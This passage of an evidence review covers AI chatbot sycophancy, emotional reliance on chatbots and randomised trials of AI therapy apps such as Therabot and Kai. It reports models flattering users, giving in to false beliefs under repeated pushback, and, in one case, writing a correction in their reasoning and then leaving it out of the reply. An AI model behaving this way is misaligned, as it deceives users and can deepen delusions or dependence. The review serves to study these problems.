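The live-chat experiment had no neutral chatbot and no group without a chatbot, so the difference of about one point could mean that flattery made people more sure of themselves, that criticism made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people often took neutral replies as approval. The flattering version was realistic, since ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 approved at similar rates when the researchers gave them the same conversations. But the experiment can't show whether someone who asks ChatGPT about a quarrel ends up less willing to apologise than someone who just thinks about it.

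It also can't show which group judged their conflict more accurately. The researchers chose kinds of conflict in which both sides could have a point, but the critical version treated every participant as in the wrong. It may therefore have made some people more willing to apologise when they had done nothing wrong. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, because Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong in all four.

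The researchers measured people's intentions but didn't follow up to see whether anyone apologised. In the imagined disputes, people also wrote a message to the other person. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Writing an apology is closer to behaviour than ticking a box, but nobody had to send it. The effect on willingness to make amends was less than half as large in real conflicts as in imagined ones, and the effect on actual apologies could be smaller still. On the other hand, each person had only one conversation, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues studied people over three weeks.

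### An experiment with a group that had no chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, filled one of these gaps. In March 2026 they asked 1,510 American adults to make ten decisions each, drawn from 30 that are common in economics research, such as how much to invest in shares or how much money to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided straight away, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

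Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, with 62% of the points it raised supporting the way the person was already leaning. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations (SD) apart. Talking to the ordinary chatbot still reduced that gap by 0.22 SD, while talking to the more flattering one made almost no difference. Most of the 249 researchers who predicted the result had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

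People can move closer together without choosing better, since a chatbot could nudge everyone towards the same mediocre choice. But on tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD, which suggests that people learned something useful despite the flattery. They may be less likely to do so when they ask about a quarrel, because a chatbot can explain how investment risk works but has only the user's account of an argument.

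People in this experiment also rated the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Stanford result, because Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary flattery with more flattery. People may like a chatbot to be on their side but not to flatter them too much.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

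The evidence on whether sycophancy has fallen is mixed, and newer models still agree with users too readily. In the broadest comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there has been no clear trend since 2024. The test covered only first replies about economic decisions, so it could have missed progress on personal advice.

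Anthropic's own measurements show signs of progress. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. These rates aren't comparable with the 87% in the Stanford study, which counted any clear approval, whether or not the user deserved it.

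Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations about relationships. A stress test used real conversations in which earlier Claude models had been sycophantic. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was one of those earlier models, the comparison was biased against it, because some of the conversations would have been chosen for its failures.

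A later comparison also suggests a small improvement. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 on Anthropic's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026).

*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) found that sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from version 2.0 to 2.5, and that the best 3.0 model only returned to the level of the best 2.0 model. This is weak evidence, because a Gemini model did the scoring and three of the five people who checked it were the author's relatives. Its more useful finding is that a short instruction to put truth before agreement greatly reduced flattery, and usually worked better than an elaborate checklist.

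Testing a model on a single reply can also make it look more reliable than it is. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who was wrong and kept disagreeing, with a new argument each time. One hundred questions were based on a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and another 100 on a stereotype. Each conversation ended when the tested model stated the false belief as fact or had given 25 replies.

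| Model | False fact: gave in within 5 replies | Within 25 | Stereotype: gave in within 5 replies | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The figures for false facts include the 2 to 8% of questions that the models got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the grader, which may have biased its own result. Few users would argue about traffic lights for 25 rounds, so the results after five replies are a better guide to ordinary use. But people do return repeatedly to painful subjects, and emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with models weakening their position. The danger is greater when the user's false belief is a delusion.

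Models sometimes give in even when their reasoning contains the right answer. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek's written reasoning called agreeing with the user a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the reply left the correction out. Tang and colleagues analysed cases where a model gave in and found the correct position in its reasoning in 50 to 89% of them. More knowledge alone would therefore probably not solve the problem.

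A single sycophancy score is a poor basis for choosing a chatbot. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 models on 240 short moral dilemmas and found that the models' ranking depended on how the user disagreed. GPT-5 mini became 38 percentage points more likely to change its verdict when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only about 5 points more likely when the user just questioned its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more often when the user only questioned it. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts, though a model that never does may also be ignoring good objections.

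Most models yielded to the user far more often on dilemmas where their answers had already varied before the user gave an opinion. For Claude Sonnet 5, a confident opinion from the user raised the chance of a changed verdict by 26 percentage points on average, but by 92 points on the ten dilemmas where it was least consistent. People often ask for advice because a decision is hard, and chatbots may be most likely to repeat the user's own opinion on such decisions.

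## Weeks of use: emotional reliance and contact with other people

The Stanford experiments on flattery measured the effects of one conversation, but many people talk to a chatbot day after day. Over time, some may become emotionally reliant on it, meaning they turn to it for comfort or company so much that it replaces contact with other people or they find it hard to stop. This could happen even if the chatbot gives good advice, since a user could get sensible answers every evening for a year and still gradually stop calling friends.

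The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI together ran the first large trial of this. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people in the United States to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral, professional voice, or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned some people to talk about anything they liked, some to discuss a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and others to discuss an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped technology.

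Participants regularly filled in questionnaires about loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot (for example, distress at being without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life).

### What the researchers assigned and what people chose

The table shows differences after four weeks, in points on each questionnaire's scale, adjusted for people's earlier scores and the time they spent talking to the chatbot. The last column shows the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily time talking to it.

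| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice vs text | Expressive voice vs text | Personal vs open topics | More daily time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Contact with people (0–5) | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

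All of these differences are small. Loneliness scores had an SD of 0.77 at the start, so a difference of 0.04 points is about 0.05 SD. Emotional dependence averaged 1.45 after the first week, close to the bottom of its scale.

The last column doesn't show that more time with ChatGPT makes people lonelier, because nobody randomly assigned the time. People had to talk for five minutes and could then continue as long as they liked. Someone whose closest friend moved away in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT for longer and also felt lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness at the start doesn't solve this problem, because the friend left later.

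The other columns compare randomly assigned groups, but they aren't purely experimental results either, because the analysis adjusted for how long people talked. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text averaged 4.4. The adjusted analysis compared people who talked for the same length of time, and a text user who talked for six minutes a day was unusually keen. If keen users are more prone to dependence, the adjustment would make text look worse than it is. Comparing the groups as assigned, regardless of how long people talked, would have avoided this.

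Across the whole trial, loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't say whether ChatGPT caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The trial also provides little evidence about heavy use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 were in the final analysis, partly because the researchers excluded those who skipped too many sessions or surveys. People who disliked the daily chats may also have been more likely to leave.

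Averages can also hide a small group at risk. In a companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and found that a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the most emotional ones.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, varied what the chatbot said. They ran five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in the United States between January and April 2026. All five involved a November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

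In the first study, people considered emotional support much more important from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. In the second study, people discussed a problem of their own with either a flattering or a neutral chatbot. Those who used the flattering one rated it 0.54 SD higher for emotional support, but no higher for practical advice. The flattering chatbot therefore offered more emotional support, which people mainly wanted from friends and family.

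In the third study, one flattering conversation led people to expect that it would take slightly more effort to feel understood by someone they would normally confide in (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

The fourth study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations on subjects such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something possibly unwise, so that flattery could cause some harm.

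People generally preferred to take personal problems to close friends and family. This preference was weaker in the flattering group than in the neutral group, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD). The flattering group was also less satisfied with its real social contact, averaging 5.51 out of 7 versus 5.70 in the neutral group (0.20 SD). An average person in the flattering group would be at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

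The paper describes people in the flattering group as "nearly as likely" to seek advice from the chatbot as from those close to them. Flattery accounts for only part of this, since the neutral group's preference for people was only 0.37 points stronger. Three weeks of regular conversations with any chatbot, or the kind of people who sign up for them, may explain much of the rest.

Drop-out was much lower than in the OpenAI and MIT trial. About 16% of people with a chatbot didn't complete all 12 conversations, and 10% of those without one didn't complete both surveys. Drop-out didn't differ significantly between conditions, so it probably doesn't explain the results.

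The satisfaction result has a more serious weakness, because the group without a chatbot didn't fill in the weekly surveys it came from. We therefore can't tell whether flattery made people less satisfied than they would have been with no chatbot. The neutral chatbot was also unusual, because the researchers used a second step to remove approving language from its replies. Ordinary GPT-4o, which tends to flatter, probably falls between the flattering and neutral chatbots, in which case switching from it to the neutral one would have a smaller effect.

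The chatbots in this study had no memory of earlier conversations. People still felt more understood by them as the weeks passed, and a chatbot that could draw on past details, such as a user's divorce, might strengthen that feeling. Nobody knows whether the effects would grow over a year or level off.

### Why a loneliness survey can't say which came first

Gallup's November 2026 survey linked using AI as a friend to more loneliness, but it measured both at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Gault quotes Gallup's researchers as saying that other circumstances may help explain the link. For example, a teenager who has just changed schools may have nobody to sit with at lunch and more free evenings to spend with a chatbot.

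A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, has the same problem. More than a third of the young people had an AI companion, and most of those who did found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives, according to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026). This fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found about effort, but some of them may have found their relatives hard to talk to before they tried a chatbot.

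In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later and told it more about themselves. People who used it more at the time of the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

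The researchers interpret this to mean that chatbot use reduces human contact, which then reduces well-being. But they measured all three at the second survey, so the order is uncertain. Chatbot use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later, once they allowed for initial well-being and later use. The study also lost 63% of its original participants, who may have been doing better or worse than those who stayed.

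### Studies that found less loneliness

Other studies have found that chatbots make people less lonely. Zhang and colleagues cite several, including *AI companions reduce loneliness* (2026) by De Freitas and colleagues and a 2024 study by Maples and colleagues of students who used chatbots based on GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues classify the De Freitas study as short-term, and think the findings may conflict partly because people differ in how their use develops over time.

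A conversation with a chatbot can make someone feel better tonight and also replace a phone call that would have kept a friendship going. In the three-week study, people felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than after talking to the other two, but their overall well-being was no better. A short experiment would detect the relief but miss any slow loss of contact with friends.

The relief still counts as a benefit. Someone awake at three in the morning with nobody to call loses little by talking to a chatbot. The same conversation may be a real loss for someone who could have talked to a patient partner in the next room. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the strength of a person's social network changed the effects of flattery on the study's main outcomes, though we might expect the harm to depend on how many friends someone has.

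Less loneliness can also come with more reliance. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a review, describes research by Liu and colleagues that identified a group of "satisfied dependents" among companion chatbot users. They reported less loneliness than other users but more problematic use. A study that measured only one of these outcomes would count this group as a success or a failure depending on which it chose.

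### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how chatbots affect regular users, by taking the chatbots away. The participants were 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses. The trial tested ChatGPT as people used it in mid-2026, so its results are less dated than those for GPT-4o.

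Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The p-value of 0.028 implies a confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero. The two-week group also reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD) and more social support (0.10 SD). Their mood and general well-being did not measurably improve.

About 84% of these people said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity, rather than for company. Some of those who gave it up asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead, and these small requests may have led to longer conversations. But only 7.7% of the written comments explicitly described turning to people in place of AI, and 42% reported little or no change in social life.

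Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for two weeks may have expected to feel better. Also, 26% of the one-day group missed the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this, but they could only adjust for differences they had measured. They also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those who relied on it most.

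The benefit did not depend on how much time people had been spending with AI each day. This is some reason to doubt that daily time itself caused the extra loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial. People who had been using ChatGPT for more months or years benefited more, perhaps because they had got out of the habit of asking other people.

### Reliance on a tutor, coach or therapist

Tutors, coaches and therapists should help people eventually solve problems, make plans and cope on their own. If someone still needs the same help a year later, it may not have worked, although some people do need long-term support.

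A company that sells subscriptions or advertising has a reason to want the opposite, because it earns more from users who keep coming back. In the fifth study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those people tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. So letting users choose a chatbot's style is unlikely to protect them from flattery.

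However, longer use isn't always worse. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people using the expressive voice spent about 40% longer with the chatbot than people using text, but showed slightly less dependence on it.

Reliance can also develop without any emotional conversation. In the same trial, dependence rose more steeply with daily use among people given impersonal topics than among those who could talk about anything. Fang and colleagues suggest that people who constantly ask a chatbot to explain things and make decisions may lose confidence in their own judgment. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot each day, so this is only a hypothesis, but it matters for tutoring and coaching, where most conversations are practical.

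Zhao and colleagues found something similar two weeks after their experiment ended. People who had given up AI for two weeks felt more competent and more in control of their choices than the one-day group, by 0.18 SD on each measure. Neither difference was clear when the experiment ended, and 29% of the original participants did not answer the later survey, so this result needs repeating.

A professional can also prepare someone for the end of the relationship, whereas a software update can suddenly take away a chatbot that someone relies on for comfort. *Irresponsible Counselors* describes a study by Laestadius and colleagues of people who depended on Replika, a companion chatbot. Some of them felt intense loss when the company abruptly changed the product.

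Fang and colleagues suggest making a chatbot more emotionally distant as a person uses it more, and having it encourage them to see other people. The encouragement is sensible, but their own results give reason to doubt that a colder chatbot would lead a lonely person to turn to friends instead. Among heavier users, those who had the neutral voice had less contact with other people and more problematic use than those who had text.

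## Therabot and the later trials of AI therapy

The studies of emotional reliance mostly involved people who were not looking for treatment. Treating a disorder, as therapy chatbots are meant to do, is harder. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that writes its own replies. Earlier ones mostly followed scripts or chose from replies written in advance.

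Therabot is a purpose-built tool that a team at Dartmouth College had been developing since 2019. The team trained its language model further on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. To test Therabot, researchers recruited 210 American adults through online advertisements who had symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 participants to use the app and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four.

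Over the full eight weeks, symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression and by 31% among those with anxiety, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. Concerns about weight and body image fell by 19% over the same period among users at risk of an eating disorder.

### How much of the 51% came from the app

People on the waiting list also got better. The researchers measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The Mental Elf's independent appraisal of the trial, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, gives the average changes for both groups.

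| Change in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.13 | −2.63 | −3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | −7.93 | −4.22 | −3.71 |

If the 7.93-point fall in Therabot users' scores was a 51% reduction, they started at about 15.5 points. From the same starting point, the waiting-list group's fall of 4.22 points would be a 27% reduction. So about half of the improvement would probably have happened without the app, and Therabot added roughly 24 percentage points.

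People improve on a waiting list partly because they tend to sign up when they feel worst. Suppose a woman's depression score drifts between 10 and 18 and averages 14. She is more likely to answer an advertisement for treatment in a week when it is 18. A month later her score will probably be closer to 14, and a fall to 14 would look like a 22% improvement even if nothing in her life had changed. Some episodes of depression also end without treatment.

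In a Swedish trial, this kind of improvement accounted for most of the apparent benefit. In *Anna vs. Judith*, Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026) assigned people with social anxiety to a waiting list or to one of two AI therapies, both running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for four weeks in 2025. The group with AI-delivered CBT improved by 0.72 SD and the waiting list by 0.54 SD, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other AI therapy explored the feelings behind people's anxiety. It was 0.43 SD ahead of the waiting list at the end of treatment, which was also not a clear difference, but it was clearly ahead a month later, by 0.65 SD. The trial had only 102 people in three groups, so it could have missed a real benefit from the CBT version.

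*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* found a similar result in young adults. Anxiety fell among those who used an AI and those who talked to human peer counsellors, but in the main analysis neither group did better than people who received no intervention.

People given Therabot did better than those on the waiting list. After four weeks, the difference was 0.84 standard deviations for anxiety (confidence interval 0.38 to 1.30) and 0.82 for weight concerns (0.26 to 1.37). These are large effects, though the intervals are wide.

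It is less clear how much patients would notice the difference in depression. The Mental Elf cites a fall of 5 points on the PHQ-9 as clinically meaningful, while a Czech-led team whose trial is described below uses about 3.3. Therabot users' total improvement passes both thresholds, but the 3.5 points the app added after four weeks pass only the lower one.

### What a waiting list can't control for

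A waiting list shows how much people would have improved anyway, but not why the treated group did better. People with Therabot got daily reminders, a new activity and a reason to expect to feel better, while people on the waiting list knew they were getting nothing. Both groups rated their own symptoms, and someone who has spent six hours with an app may look for signs that it worked.

Someone on a waiting list who has been promised treatment in two months may also put off calling a doctor or joining a running club. People on the list would then do worse than people who had never heard of the trial, and the app would look more effective than it is.

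A better comparison would be an app that takes as much time and seems as convincing but leaves out the therapy. Heinz and colleagues call for an active control group of this general kind and a comparison with in-person therapy of similar length.

Until someone runs that comparison, we should be sceptical of the claim by Nicholas Jacobson, the study's senior author, that the results are comparable to the best outpatient therapy. His trial had no therapists, so he was comparing Therabot users with patients in other studies, who may have been more or less ill or had different reasons for seeking help.

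Therabot users reported a therapeutic alliance (trust and a sense of working together) about as strong as outpatients report with human therapists. This probably helped keep them using the app. But people in the three-week study of flattery also felt understood by a chatbot, and this didn't improve their overall well-being.

### The staff who read the conversations

Trained staff read Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted the participant if something was wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as one giving medical advice.

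Whether 13 corrections is a lot depends on whether we count by message or by user. About 101 people used the app and sent an average of 260 messages each, or roughly 26,000 in all. If Therabot answered every message, staff corrected about one reply in 2,000. But if each correction involved a different person, about one user in eight got a reply that staff corrected. The count leaves out any bad reply that staff failed to recognise.

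Therabot's trial had weaker protection than the LearnLM tutoring trial, where teachers approved each message before the student saw it, but far more than a person gets from an app at home. The Therabot trial can't show what would have happened without that protection. Michael Heinz, the first author, said no generative AI was ready to work in mental health entirely on its own. Dartmouth repeated the need for clinician oversight in *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

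### Kai compared with group therapy

Kai is a purpose-built platform that people use through WhatsApp or iMessage. It combines open conversation with exercises, daily check-ins and a memory of what the user has said. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues compared Kai with face-to-face therapy and a waiting list. The trial ran from April to October 2025 and included 995 university students in Israel who reported psychological distress. For 12 weeks, a third could write to Kai whenever they liked, and another third had a weekly 90-minute group session with a licensed psychologist.

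Anxiety improved more with Kai than with group therapy, by 2.17 points on a scale from 0 to 21 (confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67). Kai's advantage over the waiting list was almost the same, at 2.15 points. Group therapy therefore had no measurable effect on anxiety in this trial, which made it no tougher a comparison than the waiting list.

A second paper, apparently on the same trial but with 977 students, gives the scores behind this result (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, 2026).

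| Average anxiety score | Before | After 12 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 |

More than half of Kai's advantage came from the other two groups getting worse. Anat Shoshani, who led the study, pointed out in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes* that the study took place during a long period of stress in Israel, when a weekly session may not have been enough. Keeping students from getting more anxious at such a time would be a real benefit. But symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell slightly in all three groups, including the waiting list, which is odd if the students' circumstances were making everyone's mental health worse.

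The therapy groups were also large, with about 20 members, so each student's equal share of a session would be about four and a half minutes. Kai users spent an estimated 82 minutes a week on the platform, all of it on their own concerns. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how Kai would compare with individual therapy.

Group therapy did help with depression, lowering PHQ-9 scores by 1.25 points compared with the waiting list. Kai lowered them by 1.91 points. Kai's lead of 0.65 points over group therapy did not meet the stricter significance threshold the researchers had set because they were testing several outcomes.

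Shoshani is also the chief psychologist of Kai.ai, the company behind the platform, according to *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026). The team took some precautions, such as having a research assistant with no ties to the company randomly assign the students. The second paper calls the trial preregistered, but the registry entry it cites is dated 12 May 2025, a month after data collection began. Only 64% of the students completed the follow-up three months later, so the evidence that the benefits lasted is weaker.

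The anxiety result also differs from earlier research. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis, found essentially no effect on anxiety across eight studies (−0.03 SD), though the chatbots reduced depression symptoms by 0.40 SD across ten studies. Kai may be better than the chatbots in those studies, or its comparison groups may have had an unusually difficult few months. Another trial, run in a calmer place by people who don't work for the company, would help settle this.

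Students given Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. That makes sense for those who had recovered, but others may have felt just well enough to put off treatment they still needed. Shoshani herself told HCPLive that she would not describe the result as AI being better than therapy.

Like Therabot, Kai was backed by human staff. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* reports that licensed clinicians reviewed conversations the software flagged as risky and could contact the student, and that a human support team was available around the clock. The trial excluded students who were acutely suicidal, already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

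### A therapy app compared with ordinary ChatGPT

Most people who want support from a chatbot use a general-purpose one, so it matters whether a therapy app does better. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared the two between late 2024 and early 2025. For three weeks, 44 adults were supposed to have three sessions a week with ChatMind, an app that guides people from describing a problem to choosing a small step towards solving it. Another 60 were supposed to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o, or GPT-4o mini once they reached their message limit) equally often about whatever was bothering them. A third group of 43 was given neither.

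Both chatbots reduced depression scores compared with no treatment, ChatMind by 2.67 points on the PHQ-9 and ChatGPT by 2.47. Neither had a clear effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression, which assesses how much depression interferes with daily life. The lack of a clear effect on that measure is a reason for caution about the PHQ-9 results.

ChatMind outperformed ChatGPT by 0.19 points, but the confidence interval runs from 2.59 points in ChatMind's favour to 2.20 in ChatGPT's. Either chatbot could therefore be better than the other by about as much as each outperformed no treatment. The trial found no evidence that the therapy app was superior, but it was much too small to show that the two were equally good.

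The study also lost many participants. The paper's text implies that 37% did not complete the final survey, while one of its tables puts the drop-out rate at 52%. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. This may be partly because people needed a promotional code to use ChatMind, but low completion still matters because a treatment has to be one that people will keep using.

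Because these trials all used the PHQ-9, we can put their results side by side.

| Chatbot and length of treatment | Compared with | Extra improvement (PHQ-9 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot, 4 weeks | Waiting list | 3.5 |
| ChatMind, 3 weeks | No treatment | 2.7 |
| ChatGPT, 3 weeks | No treatment | 2.5 |
| Kai, 12 weeks | Waiting list | 1.9 |
| Kai, 12 weeks | Group therapy | 0.7 (not clear) |
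| ChatMind, 3 weeks | ChatGPT | 0.2 (not clear) |

We can't use the table to rank the chatbots, because the trials enrolled different groups of people. Therabot users with depression started at about 15.5 points and the students in the Kai trial at about 8, so the students had less room to improve. But within both trials that had a second treatment, the chatbot had a smaller lead over people who were also doing something about their problems than over people who weren't. The coaching trials had the same pattern. Some of the benefit may come from what these treatments share, such as setting aside time to describe a problem and think about what to do next.

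### Limbic and the grading of single sessions

In March 2026 the British company Limbic announced that its AI had outscored human therapists in a study published in *Nature Medicine*. The study, *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 227 people to live, unscripted sessions with a licensed CBT therapist, an ordinary language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), or one of the same models with Limbic's software added. The software does clinical reasoning that guides what the model writes.

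Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted each session. They used the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which covers skills such as structuring a session and helping patients question their own thoughts. According to Limbic's summary, models with its software scored 43% higher on average than the same models without it, and also outscored the human therapists. About 74% of the sessions with Limbic's software scored above the cutoff for the top 10% of human sessions.

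This shows that an AI can produce a session that experts consider good CBT, but the raters judged only one conversation, not whether anyone recovered. Even for human therapists, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber found in a 2010 meta-analysis almost no relationship, on average, between how well therapists followed or applied a method and how much their patients improved.

The comparison also favoured the AI in some ways. Everyone communicated by text, and there were only six human therapists, according to Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*. Therapists normally hear a patient's voice and see when a question upsets them, and few have trained to work by typing. Six therapists are too few to represent the profession, just as nine human tutors per section were too few in *StudentBench*. Researchers at Limbic, which sells the software, ran the study.

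Limbic's reported recovery rates come from ordinary users of its app, not from the randomised sessions. Among people with the most exposure to the clinical software, 52% recovered, compared with 33% of those with less. The software is most active in structured therapy sessions, so people who complete more of those get more exposure, and they may also be more determined to get better. Some users were also seeing human therapists in Britain's National Health Service. The difference of 19 percentage points is therefore a poor estimate of the software's effect.

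Another study suggests that chatbots without such software vary in quality between sessions, so a patient could easily have a good first session and a poor second one. According to PsyPost's *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, the chatbot reached the threshold for competence on the same scale, 40 points out of 66, in only 30 of 65 sessions.

### When good treatment is uncomfortable

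The hardest part of CBT for a chatbot may be refusing to comfort people. In exposure therapy, one of the main treatments for anxiety disorders, people face what they fear in planned steps, without doing the things they normally do to feel safe. A man who fears contamination might touch a door handle and then not wash his hands for an hour. His anxiety rises at first, but if he stays with it, he can learn that the disaster he expected doesn't happen and that he can bear the feeling.

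Reassurance interferes with this. If he asks a friend whether the handle was dirty and the friend says it was fine, he feels better at once, but he has learned that he needs to ask, so he will want to ask next time. A therapist would notice the pattern and decline to answer, after explaining why.

A chatbot will usually answer at any hour, however many times someone asks. It may not recognise the question as part of the disorder, because "Can you catch anything from a door handle?" is reasonable to ask once. Each reply can be accurate and kind while the conversation as a whole makes the problem worse.

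Training on users' ratings probably pushes models in this direction, as it does towards flattery. Developers also train models to avoid upsetting vulnerable people. This is sensible in an emergency, but a model that treats all distress as dangerous will try to end it when the patient needs to stay with it. Exposure has to suit the person and go at a pace they have agreed to, so a chatbot could also do harm by pushing a frightened user too far.

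None of these trials isolated this problem. The CBT version in the Swedish trial included exposure exercises, and a second AI checked each reply against treatment guidelines before the user saw it. But the conversations were encrypted on users' phones, so nobody could check whether users did the exercises or whether the AI talked them out of their discomfort.

### Why the results don't carry over to ChatGPT

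ChatGPT might also help people with depression, and the small trial by Kuta and colleagues is some evidence that it can. But Therabot, the AI therapist reported to have halved depression, was trained on therapy dialogues and had a button for reaching a crisis line, and staff read what it wrote.

The tr participants also differ from the users of general-purpose chatbots. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and the Swedish trial excluded people at substantial risk of suicide. Anyone can use a general-purpose chatbot, including people with psychosis or in immediate danger. The trials' average results can't show how a chatbot treats people the trials would have excluded.

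The trials were also short, with treatment lasting three to twelve weeks, so they can't show whether someone who uses a chatbot for a year stays well or comes to depend on it. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students used the platform about twice as much as the least lonely and had the largest falls in anxiety. That is encouraging over 12 weeks, but such heavy use by lonely people would be a worry over a longer period.

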